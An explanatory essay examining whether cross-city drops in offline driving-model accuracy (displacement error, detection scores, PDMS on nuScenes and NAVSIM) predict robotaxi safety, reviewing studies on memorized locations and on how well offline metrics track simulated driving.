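# Do Offline Accuracy Drops Between Cities Predict How Safely a Robotaxi Drives in a New One?

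## What is a cross-city accuracy drop, and what could it predict?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. The largest American operator, Google's sister company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It is adding cities quickly. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and Waymo has since expanded to Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with employees as the first riders.

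Researchers who test driving models on recorded data repeatedly find that the models score worse, sometimes much worse, in cities that were not in their training data. This loss of accuracy is called a cross-city drop. The strictest test is zero-shot transfer, in which the model is not trained or adjusted for the new city before the test.

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran such a test on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. They trained a model on one city, scored it on unseen scenes from that same city, and then scored it on the other. For error measures they express the drop as a ratio:

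R = error in the new city / error in the home city

A ratio of 1 means that the model lost no accuracy. For the distance errors defined below, the Boston-to-Singapore ratios run from 1.2 to almost 10, depending on the model. *CityGen* (2026) attributes such drops to differences in the look of the streets, the layout of the roads and the patterns of traffic. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) had already called for research on how detectors cope with other countries, driving directions, road markings and vegetation.

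### Perception, prediction and planning

Engineers usually split driving into three jobs. Perception detects what is around the car, using cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning sets the car's path, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes as a timed series of waypoints. For example, if a cyclist is riding towards a parked van, perception locates them both, prediction forecasts that the cyclist will swing out, and planning slows the car.

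In a modular system, each job has its own software, and errors in one module carry over to the next. If the planner receives the wrong position for a cyclist, it will plan a path around the wrong spot. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists these compounding errors and the loss of information between modules among the weaknesses of modular designs.

An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions as a single task. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) uses the example of a ball: engineers building a modular system must first decide that "ball" is a type of object worth detecting, while an end-to-end model can learn for itself which visual patterns call for braking. The term "end-to-end" has since broadened. Many current end-to-end models still detect objects and draw maps internally, but their training ties those steps to the quality of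 the final plan (Guan, Liu and colleagues, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

The merger matters for new cities because an end-to-end model typically passes all its images through one shared network. Naeinian and colleagues argue that if this network has learned features specific to Boston, the planner that relies on it may fail badly in other cities.

### Offline and closed-loop evaluation

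Offline evaluation, which researchers also call open-loop, is like testing a learner driver with a dashcam recording. Every few seconds, the instructor pauses the video, asks where she would steer, and compares her answer with what the recorded driver did. If she would have drifted towards the kerb, the instructor marks an error and the video resumes from the middle of the lane.

If she were driving, the same drift would move the car too near the kerb. She would then see the road from a position she has seldom practised, and the drivers around her would react. She might make things worse, or she might notice the drift and correct it, which she couldn't do at the kitchen table. Closed-loop evaluation lets a model drive in this way, in simulation or on a road, so that its errors change what happens next.

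### What the offline scores measure

Displacement error is the distance in metres between the model's path and the recorded one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of this distance over successive moments, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment. Papers on nuScenes usually report an average and call it L2. Displacement error doesn't measure how dangerous a path is. Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked truck with half a metre to spare. A path one metre further from the truck and a path one metre closer both have an error of one metre, but the closer one hits the truck.

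The offline collision rate addresses part of this problem by measuring the share of planned paths that overlap a recorded object. It is not a rate of real crashes. One of the models that Naeinian and colleagues trained on Boston has an offline collision rate of 0.32% in that city, over plans that look three seconds ahead. An hour contains 1,200 three-second stretches, so a car that crashed at that rate would do so about four times an hour. The rate is this high partly because the model cannot revise its plan, as a moving car does many times in three seconds, and partly because recorded road users cannot brake or step aside.

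Two further scores grade perception alone. For mean average precision (mAP), a detection counts as correct if its centre lies close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class. Average precision then condenses two quantities into one number between 0 and 1: the share of reported objects that exist, and the share of existing objects that the detector reports. On nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues compute it with tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres for each of ten classes and take the mean. Matching by centres separates finding an object from judging its exact extent, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) puts the second skill back in:

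NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of five accuracy terms) / 10

Each accuracy term is 1 minus the detector's average error, with errors above 1 counted as 1. The five errors are in position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. A detector with an mAP of 0.40 and an error of 0.5 on every term would score (2.0 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.45. Neither score accounts for which objects matter most for driving. Because mAP averages over classes, traffic cones count as much as pedestrians.

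The most elaborate of the common scores is PDMS, from a benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. The model sees a real recorded moment and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while the other road users replay their recorded paths, and the benchmark computes

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 for a clean plan, 0.5 if the car hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
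- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves it.
- TTC (time to collision) falls from 1 to 0 if the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would at any moment come too close to a collision.
- C (comfort) checks the plan's acceleration and jerk against fixed limits.
- EP (ego progress) compares the distance the car covers along its route with what a rule-based planner judges safely achievable.

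A plan that passes every check but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or about 0.92. If the same plan comes too close to another car, its score falls to 0.50. If it leaves the road, it scores 0 whatever its other results. Recorded human drivers average 94.8 on the 100-point version of the score.

Naeinian and colleagues call this test closed-loop, but *NAVSIM* uses the more accurate term "non-reactive". The model receives input once and cannot respond to what happens next, and other road users do not react to it. PDMS therefore belongs with the offline scores, though it reflects driving more closely than a distance in metres does.

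### Crashes per million miles

Road safety is measured in a different unit, incidents per million miles (IPMM). Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million rider-only miles. Its human benchmark, an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, is 3.77. That estimate comes from police records, corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo makes the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

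An offline score measures one model's performance moment by moment, while a crash rate depends on the model, the sensors, the maps, the remote staff, the choice of streets and the behaviour of everyone nearby. The two also cover very different amounts of driving. The nuScenes test scenes total about 25 minutes each for Boston and Singapore, or about four miles per city at the recording cars' average speed of 16 km/h. At Waymo's rate, an injury crash happens about once in 1.5 million miles. An offline test will therefore almost never include a crash, though it can count errors that might lead to one.

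### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether offline drops predict safety depends on what the word is supposed to mean.

*Forecasting* is the most demanding sense of "predict", because it would mean converting a given fall in PDMS into a number of extra injury crashes per million miles. Somebody would first have to measure how the two are related for the same system in many cities. Even crash records can forecast poorly after a move to a new city. The safety engineer Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change or expansion of the operating area can weaken the predictive power of past data.

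A *ranking* prediction only has to get the order right, such as which of two cities is riskier for a given system, or which of two software versions is safer in a given city. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test a claim of this type and find that, across eight planners, the order by PDMS largely matches the order by simulated driving, with some exceptions. But they compare planners on fixed benchmarks, and a score that ranks planners well could still be poor at ranking cities.

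The least demanding use of an accuracy drop is as a *warning*. Failing an eye test is reason enough to require a driver to wear glasses, even though the test can't give the probability that they will crash next year. In the same way, a large drop could be a sign that a launch needs more work. Naeinian and colleagues mean something similar when they call zero-shot transfer a "practical stress test". A drop can be a useful warning even if it has no value as a forecast. But it fails as a warning if it is small before a dangerous launch, or if it is large in every new city and so can't help a company choose between them.

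### Too pessimistic or too optimistic?

Some could argue that offline drops overstate the danger because they measure zero-shot transfer, and no careful company would launch that way. The benchmark model has been trained on one city, has no second system to check it, and gets no local preparation. In Sacramento, Waymo (2026) began by having people drive its cars manually to familiarize the system with the city. Waymo describes a "generalizable Driver" whose performance it compares with a proven baseline in each new city and then refines for local peculiarities, "which are becoming fewer with every city". Before release, the company also assembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

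Waymo is describing its own product here, not academic benchmarks, and it has an interest in the conclusion. Independent experiments give the argument some support, since modest preparation already reduces the losses. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of people driving there, and the adapted policies clearly beat the zero-shot ones. The gains are not always large. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a Boston-trained model adjusted itself while it processed scenes from three Singapore districts and recovered 10% to 36% of the lost path accuracy.

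The opposing claim is that offline drops understate the danger, because benchmarks average over ordinary driving while a new city's worst hazards are rare and local. About three-quarters of nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM*. On the unfiltered recordings behind NAVSIM, a rule that only holds speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, against 91 for human drivers. NAVSIM filters out the easy scenes for that reason, but filtering cannot add hazards that the recording cars never met. Its original score also leaves out stop signs and traffic lights, so a plan loses no points for running a red light if it hits nothing.

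In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving-car safety for almost thirty years, expects every tenfold growth of a fleet to turn a new set of rare events into regular problems. One of Koopman's examples is a Waymo car that could not handle a road closure around a California grass fire, so a police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman adds that a good average can hide "risk hot spots", such as harm concentrated on children or failures around stopped school buses. Koopman is criticizing the industry's use of crash statistics drawn from millions of miles, but the objection applies even more strongly to a test that covers four miles.

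These positions are partly compatible, because a drop could overstate the risk of everyday collisions in a new city and give no information about the risk from its flooded underpasses.

### From score to crash

A simple sum shows where the two sides disagree:

crashes per million miles = E × s × c + H

E is the number of perception, prediction and planning errors the system makes per million miles. Here s is the share of those errors that get past the other safeguards (maps, duplicate sensors, cautious planning, remote help), and c is the share of these uncaught errors that end in a crash. H covers crashes from hazards the benchmarks leave out.

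A cross-city drop is evidence only about E, and it is indirect because it comes from recordings and from a model with no local preparation. Those who think drops overstate the danger expect local data and testing to reduce E before launch, and s and c to stay small. Those who think drops understate it worry about H, and about s because the safeguards may not be independent. If one unfamiliar condition makes the camera, the map and the planner fail together (a common-cause failure), s rises along with E. Crash records show only the total on the left-hand side, so a city with a large drop and a low crash rate could have strong safeguards, few local hazards, or an offline score that was never closely related to E.

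## How large are the measured drops, and how much depends on the metric?

Published cross-city results range from no loss to a roughly fiftyfold rise in offline collisions. Differences between models explain part of that range, and much of the rest comes from the choice of metric and baseline score.

### Boston to Singapore

The largest absolute rises in displacement error and offline collisions come from the nuScenes experiment by Naeinian and colleagues. They tested one end-to-end planner, LAW, with 19 versions of the network that turns camera images into features. LAW's original image network, a Swin Transformer, was pretrained on labelled photographs. After the planner was trained on Boston with this network, its average displacement error was 0.60 m in Boston and 5.86 m in Singapore, and its offline collision rate was 0.32% in Boston and 6.19% in Singapore. The Singapore figures are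 9.77 and 19.34 times the Boston figures (the abstract of the paper's first version gives the second ratio as 19.43, apparently a slip).

A plan with an error this large is close to useless. The Swin model was already off by 3.55 m after one second, when the recording cars had travelled about 4.4 m on average. A model that always predicted that the car would stand still would have an average error of roughly 9 m.

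Another of the 19 models used I-JEPA, a network that learns from unlabelled images by predicting the content of hidden patches. Its displacement error was nearly the same as the Swin model's, at 0.60 m in Boston and 5.87 m in Singapore, a ratio of 9.78. But its offline collision rate rose only from 0.34% to 1.76%, a ratio of 5.18, and the Swin model's rate in Singapore was three and a half times as high. The difference between the models was greatest early in the plan. After one second, 0.14% of the I-JEPA model's plans overlapped an object, against 5.66% of the Swin model's. Displacement error can hide such a difference because a plan that lags behind the recorded car on an open road can be as many metres off as one that veers into the next lane.

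A smaller I-JEPA network that the team had pretrained on nuScenes images was at the mild end of the range. Its displacement ratio was 1.20 and its collision ratio was 0.75, meaning its offline collision rate was lower in Singapore than at home. But its home collision rate was 0.65%, twice the Swin model's, which left more room for improvement. nuScenes also contains both cities, so unless the pretraining left out Singapore, the network had already processed unlabelled images of the city before being tested there. After training on Singapore, the same kind of network did badly in Boston, with an error of 3.50 m and an offline collision rate of 6.53%.

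Naeinian and colleagues made more cautious claims in their revised abstract of June 2026. They omitted the ratios and claimed only that "some" methods of this kind substantially reduce the loss. They also reported gains on NAVSIM in "several" single-city settings, whereas in the first version they reported gains in all of them.

The caution is justified because the nuScenes models were trained on only 2.1 hours of driving in Boston or 1.7 hours in Singapore, which is tiny by the standards of any company with a fleet. Every figure also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much a repeat would differ. One large network with no pretraining, trained on the Singapore data, scored 0.68 m in Boston, better than the Swin model's 1.11 m, while a mid-sized network from the same family scored 3.79 m. The gap might be due to size or luck. In the first version's supplement, several rows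 labelled as home-city results exactly repeat the new-city figures, so I would not rely heavily on any one entry.

### Ratios on small baselines

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tested a different planner, a Boston-trained SparseDrive model, in three Singapore districts. SparseDrive detects objects and lane lines before it plans. The table gives the paper's reported scores for the model without adaptation; the ratios and differences are calculated from those scores.

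| Test area | Displacement error | Ratio to Boston | Offline collision rate | Ratio to Boston | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – | – |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 1.8 | 0.10% | 10 | 0.09 |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 1.7 | 0.45% | 45 | 0.44 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 2.2 | 0.51% | 51 | 0.50 |

By collision ratio, SparseDrive in Holland Village looks far worse than the Swin model, at 51 against 19. Yet its collision rate rose by half a percentage point, while the Swin model's rose by almost six. The reason is visible if the ratio is written as

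R = 1 + (rise in the error rate) / (error rate at home)

SparseDrive's home rate is 0.01%, so a rise of 0.50 percentage points gives a ratio of 51. The same rise from the Swin model's home rate of 0.32% would give a ratio of 2.6.

A rate of 0.01% is also hard to measure. If the Boston score comes from the usual 25 minutes of test scenes, it covers about 3,000 plans. A rate of 0.01% is then a third of a plan, which would be one overlap at one of the three time horizons the score averages over. A second overlap would have halved the Holland Village ratio. A count of one is compatible with a true average between about 0.03 and 5.6. The printed 0.01% could also be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, which puts the ratio between 34 and 102.

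A poor baseline has the opposite effect. One of Naeinian and colleagues' Singapore-trained models, built on an image network called DINOv2, had very little accuracy to lose when it moved to Boston. Its displacement error was 3.69 m in Singapore and 3.80 m in Boston, a ratio of 1.03, so the transfer looks almost perfect.

SparseDrive and the Swin model had nearly the same displacement error in Boston, but in Singapore the error was roughly twice as high for one model and almost ten times as high for the other. The Boston-to-Singapore drop therefore depends on the model, so a company can't apply a single published figure to its own software.

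### The choice of comparison

Naeinian and colleagues conclude that moving from Boston to Singapore is consistently harder than moving back, and they suspect that the switch from right-hand to left-hand traffic is part of the reason. The Swin model's displacement ratio was 9.77 going to Singapore and 1.28 going to Boston, and 17 of the 19 models had a higher ratio going to Singapore. But many of the Singapore-trained models already had large errors in Singapore, which keeps their ratios low. Measured by error in metres, Singapore was the harder destination for only 12 of the 19.

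The NAVSIM results cover four cities, which makes the problem easier to see. The next table shows PDMS on the 100-point scale for TransFuser, a planner that combines cameras and lidar. Naeinian and colleagues trained it on each city separately and then on all four together.

| Training city (hours of data) | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas (72.7) | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
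| Boston (12.1) | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh (9.7) | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore (5.8) | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four (100.3) | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

Each row follows one model from city to city. The Boston model scores 31.8 points lower in Singapore than in Boston, but 2.0 points higher in Las Vegas. The Singapore model scores higher in every other city than in Singapore. These differences reflect both how hard each city's test scenes are and how unfamiliar the city is.

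Within each column, the test scenes stay the same and the training data changes. In Singapore, the model trained on Boston data does as well as the local one (41.5 against 41.0), so this comparison shows no cross-city drop. In Boston, the model trained on Singapore data trails the local one by 27.8 points. This reverses the earlier asymmetry, since transfer from Singapore to Boston is now harder than transfer from Boston to Singapore.

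Comparing models within a column also has a weakness, because the amounts of training data differ by a factor of twelve. The Singapore model had less than six hours of training data, so its score is a low baseline. The model trained on all four cities scores 59.9 in Singapore, 18.4 points more than the Boston model. The Boston model's drop in Singapore is therefore about 32 points compared with its own score in Boston and 18 points compared with the four-city model, but there is no drop compared with the Singapore model.

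I think the right comparison depends on who is asking. A company that knows its safety record in Boston and wants to know what will change in Singapore needs the row, which compares the same model's scores in both cities. The row includes the difficulty of Singapore's streets, which the company's cars will also face. Someone deciding whether to collect local training data needs the column, which compares models trained in different cities on the same test city.

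### New cities and new streets

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that the home score, which all of these comparisons treat as a measure of driving skill, partly measures memory. In NAVSIM's standard split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene, so a model can do well at a junction by remembering its layout from an earlier drive.

They redrew the split so that the training and test areas do not touch, which cut the overlap to 0.2% and kept all four cities in each part. They then trained planners on both versions and tested them on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which were in either training set. Training on the disjoint split lowered the PDMS of all three planners that use sensors. DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and lidar, lost 6.1 points, Latent TransFuser, which uses only cameras, lost 3.8, and DrivoR, a recent leader on the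 benchmark, lost 3.4. A fourth planner, which receives only the car's own motion and so cannot recognize a place, lost 1.5. Its loss gives a rough idea of how much the scores are affected by differences between the training sets that are unrelated to memory.

The location of the losses supports the memory explanation. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed within 5 m in the same direction. Everywhere else it was 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The planners that draw an internal map also drew roads outside every camera's view almost as accurately as visible roads, if they had trained on the original split.

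Poh and colleagues then removed every Pittsburgh scene from the original training set and tested the planners on Pittsburgh. This is the cleanest cross-city comparison discussed here, because the test scenes stay the same, 91% of the training data remains, and the results for the two planners that use sensors are averages over three training runs. DiffusionDrive fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and Latent TransFuser from 79.4 to 68.8, a loss of about 11 points each. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points. In the other three cities, scores moved by less than one point.

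The eleven-point drop is much smaller than the single-city experiments would suggest. When Naeinian and colleagues trained Latent TransFuser on Las Vegas alone, it scored 50.9 in Pittsburgh, 23.5 points below their version trained on all four cities. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models differently, but it suggests that training on several cities shrinks the drop in a new one. This matters for a company that already drives in many cities.

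It is also unclear how much of the 11 points comes from Pittsburgh as a city. Under the disjoint split, the planners trained on other Pittsburgh streets. At Pittsburgh places that the original training drives had covered, DiffusionDrive still lost 16.1 points and Latent TransFuser 7.7. The hold-out test used different scenes, so one cannot subtract one figure from the other. But unfamiliar streets could account for a large part of the apparent city effect.

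In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) also removed Pittsburgh from the training data, but they found no drop for DrivoR. They concluded instead that memorized locations are unlikely to explain high scores. They used a two-stage test from NAVSIM's second version. The first stage uses recorded images. The second moves the car off its recorded path and uses computer-generated views of what its cameras would have seen from there.

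When Poh and colleagues repeated the hold-out on the recorded first-stage scenes alone, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points and Latent TransFuser about 16 on that version's score, so the change of benchmark version does not explain the disagreement. The generated views might explain it, because a remembered route could help less from a position that no training car ever occupied. A planner trained on the city would then do about as well there as one trained without it, and the drop would vanish. The choice of planner might matter too, since Poh and colleagues did not run the Pittsburgh hold-out on DrivoR. Under their disjoint split, however, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at previously visited places in Pittsburgh. I find their evidence convincing for recorded scenes, but they leave the question open for generated ones.

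A benchmark meant to measure understanding shouldn't reward memory of particular streets, but such memory isn't necessarily a flaw in a robotaxi. A robotaxi is designed to know the streets it covers every day, and it carries a detailed map of them. The inflated home score may therefore fairly reflect ordinary driving in an established city, while the lower score may reflect driving on a street that is new to the system.

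### One change, many metrics

Poh and colleagues also trained SparseDrive on a version of nuScenes with separate training and test streets. The model and the change are the same for every metric, so comparing its scores shows how much the measured drop depends on the metric.

| SparseDrive's score | Original split | Disjoint split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, NDS | 0.525 | 0.444 | 15% lower |
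| Object detection, mAP | 0.418 | 0.328 | 22% lower |
| Displacement error | 0.61 m | 0.76 m | 25% higher |
| Map drawing, mean precision | 55.1 | 22.3 | 59% lower |
| Offline collision rate | 0.08% | 0.79% | about 10 times higher |

This result can be accurately reported as either a 15% loss or a tenfold deterioration. The tenfold figure again looks large because the baseline is small, as the rate rose by only 0.7 percentage points, to 0.79%. That is still higher than SparseDrive's rate in any of the three Singapore districts after training on Boston alone. The test scenes differ, but this is another hint that a change of city is not a special kind of change for these models.

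CityTransfer-Bench, the benchmark that *CityGen* introduced, shows a similar spread for an actual change of city. It tests models trained only on Singapore in Boston and compares them with reference models trained on both cities. The score for labelling the road layout around the car fell by 43%, from 76.0 to 43.5, and the detector's mAP fell by 38%, from 16.5 to 10.2 on a 100-point scale. The planner's results worsened less. Its displacement error rose by 20%, from 0.87 to 1.05 m, and its offline collision rate rose by 18%, from 0.37% to 0.44%. The reference models also had more than twice as much training data, so geography does not account for all of each drop in performance.

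A separate model performs each of these three tasks, so the figures don't measure how one system's perception errors affect its plans. A planner can also rely on information that doesn't change between cities. Löwens and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found that a model could score surprisingly high on nuScenes using the car's speed and a navigation command, without cameras. On a straight road, a planner can match the next three seconds of a recording with little visual information.

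Sometimes a change improves one metric and worsens another, so a team's decision to keep it could depend on which metric they track. As one remedy, *CityGen* tested adding synthetic driving images from a generator called Panacea to the Singapore training data. In Boston, the planner's displacement error then fell from 1.045 to 0.982 m, but its offline collision rate rose from 0.442% to 0.555%.

Averages can hide poor results in the scenes that matter most. *Coordinating Perception and Planning* separately evaluates the Singapore scenes with the strongest interaction between road users, which make up less than 5% of the test data. On these scenes, the Boston-trained SparseDrive had a displacement error of 0.84 m, lower than its average in any of the three districts. Its offline collision rate was still 1.15%, more than double the rate in Holland Village, because even a small error can cause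 a collision in close traffic.

### What a lost point means for safety

Poh and colleagues show that the loss of three to six points of PDMS comes mostly from an increase in scenes where the planner scored zero. On the disjoint split, the share of such scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive, from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, and less steeply, from 12.1% to 15.1%, for Latent TransFuser. On the remaining scenes, none of the three lost more than 1.4 points on average. This pattern is worse for safety than the average drop suggests, because an operator can more easily tolerate a car that makes slightly less progress everywhere than one that fails outright in about twice as many scenes.

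A planner can score zero without crashing, because leaving the drivable area is enough. On one narrow Pittsburgh road, two planners trained on the disjoint split steered a few decimetres further left than their counterparts and scored 0 instead of 0.98. Complete failures roughly doubled for both DrivoR and DiffusionDrive, but DiffusionDrive's loss looks more dangerous. Half of DrivoR's total loss comes from road exits of less than half a metre, and none comes from collisions on the road. Nearly half of DiffusionDrive's loss comes from road exits of more than half a metre, and almost a quarter comes from collisions.

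The main experiment in *Driving on Memory* gives another reason not to treat score points as a measure of danger. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera input from the test scene with stored camera features from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. The planner had information about the street but could not see the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights there at that moment. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with working cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features.

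On NAVSIM, DrivoR's score fell 2.6 points when it could not see any current traffic and 3.4 points when it was trained on the disjoint split. On a real road, not seeing traffic would be far more dangerous. It lowered the score so little because each plan lasts only four seconds, the car's initial speed and braking often indicate what the recorded driver was about to do, and the planner drove more slowly where traffic is usually dense.

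The 11-point loss in Pittsburgh shows that these planners make more errors in a city they have not trained in, and that the errors are concentrated in particular scenes. This evidence is not enough to convert the loss into extra crashes per million miles. A company would get the most use from the list of scenes that went from a good score to zero, because its safety drivers could visit those streets and see whether the complete system makes the same mistakes.

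## Do offline scores predict how well a model drives?

A drop in offline accuracy is a reason to worry only if models that score worse on recordings also drive worse. Researchers check this by scoring a set of models on recorded data, letting each one drive (nearly always in a simulator) and comparing the results. In most of these studies, displacement error predicts driving performance poorly. Detection scores and PDMS usually rank models in roughly the same order as their driving results, with some important exceptions. But nearly every study compares many models in the same place, whereas a robotaxi company entering a new city is moving one system to a different place.

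The studies summarize the agreement with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. At 1 or −1, one measure determines the other exactly, and at 0 it doesn't help predict the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. A useful offline error measure should correlate negatively with driving quality, since smaller errors should go with better driving. Some papers report the correlation without its sign.

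### Steering error

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They saved each model at 11 points during training and tested each saved version on 25 trips through a town with traffic. The offline score was the mean squared difference between the model's steering and an automated expert's.

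Among the half of the versions with the best offline scores, the correlation between steering error and completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar offline accuracy, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The crashing model had made a large but brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

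Better metrics and better test data both raised the correlation. When the team counted how often a model chose the wrong direction out of left, straight and right, it rose to 0.65. When they kept the squared error but added images from two cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right, it rose to 0.77. The side cameras show roughly what a car would see after turning away from the recorded path, so this test includes some of the situations a model has to recover from.

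### Object detection scores

Detection scores have predicted driving performance better. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors, one at a time, in the same driving system on 36 CARLA routes of about 1.5 km each. The main outcome was CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The team also counted collisions separately.

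| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| mAP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Planner-centric, average displacement | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Planner-centric, final displacement | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The table shows the size of each correlation but not its sign. The planner-centric scores, which compare the path planned from detected objects with the path planned from the true ones, did worse than mAP, even though they are meant to count only the errors that matter for driving. A version of mAP that weights nearby objects more heavily had the strongest correlation with collisions, at 0.96. It correlated less strongly with the driving score than ordinary mAP did, because it gives higher scores to cautious cars that complete less of their routes.

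These figures probably overstate how well a benchmark score would predict driving. Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from logs of each detector's own drives, so the test data included the situations the car got into while using that detector. A benchmark recorded by human drivers doesn't contain those situations. The simulator also supplied the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights, and the team tested only one planner. Another company's planner might depend on different details. Offline testing is still attractive because the scores took about four minutes to compute, while a single driving test took three days.

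### Displacement error and PDMS

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of planners. It tested 83, from simple rules such as holding a constant speed to neural networks. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the score for simulated driving. An extended version of PDMS, calculated from a single plan per scene, had a correlation of 0.83 with that score. All the planners received the true positions of other road users, so the results don't account for perception errors.

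Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, including end-to-end planners that work from sensor data. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, although the figures they print give about −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero, but seven planners are too few to rule out a relation, since a value of −0.36 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5. Cao and colleagues' results for 83 planners are therefore stronger evidence against displacement error as a predictor of driving score.

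For PDMS, the rank correlation across eight planners was 0.90, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Its components had lower correlations, at 0.83 for ego progress, 0.71 for drivable area compliance, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for collisions.

The offline collision score predicts driving poorly partly because of a ceiling effect. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so the score could hardly separate them, even if avoiding collisions offline is relevant to driving. WoTE and SparseDriveV2 both scored 98.5, but their driving scores were 61.7 and 89.2.

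Wang and colleagues' other reason is a trade-off between safety and progress. Braking early and keeping large gaps improves a planner's safety scores, but the car may then block traffic, run out of time or fail to merge. Their example is SafeDrive, which had the best scores for collisions, road exits and time to collision but came fifth in simulated driving. They attribute this ranking to its lower progress score and the simulator's penalties for slow driving.

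The trade-off doesn't explain SafeDrive's result well. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight planners, above two that drove better. Wang and colleagues also state that the driving score in this comparison reports slow driving separately, so the penalty for it should not have lowered SafeDrive's score. The trade-off is clearer in *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, where two planners had almost equal driving scores (0.65 and 0.63), but one covered more of its routes and the other committed fewer infractions.

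A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure would get a poor driving score but might still have few serious crashes. The low correlation of 0.45 with driving scores therefore doesn't prove that offline collision checks fail to predict collisions. Schreier and colleagues counted collisions, and their detection scores predicted those slightly better than they predicted the driving score.

### Weaker and negative correlations

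*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) revisited Codevilla and colleagues' question with 82 models that controlled speed as well as steering, on longer routes with heavier traffic. The count of wrong directions had reached a correlation of 0.65 with completed trips in the earlier study, but reached only 0.22 with the driving score in this one. Part of the difference comes from the change in outcome. PDMS also predicted driving less well than in NAVSIM's own tests, possibly because the traffic in CARLA reacts to the car.

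Their remedy gives more weight to errors at moments when the model is unsure. They run the same image through the network several times while randomly switching off parts of it. If the answers differ widely, they treat the model as uncertain and scale up its error at that moment. This metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 higher than the best earlier metric. It had an advantage over the simpler metrics because it sums several errors whose weights the team optimized.

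They also tested physical model cars. A small indoor robot faced traffic lights and moving toys, and a larger remote-controlled car drove a route across a pedestrian plaza with five turns and three people crossing. Indoors, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with every measure of driving. On the plaza, it best predicted completed trips, but the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. These are the only physical drives in any of the studies discussed here, and they are weak evidence of how a two-tonne car would perform in city traffic.

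*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 versions of its own planner, also called iPad, saved at different points in training. Versions with higher overall offline scores and more progress drove better, but versions with better offline scores for collisions and time to collision drove worse. Versions with lower displacement error tended to drive better.

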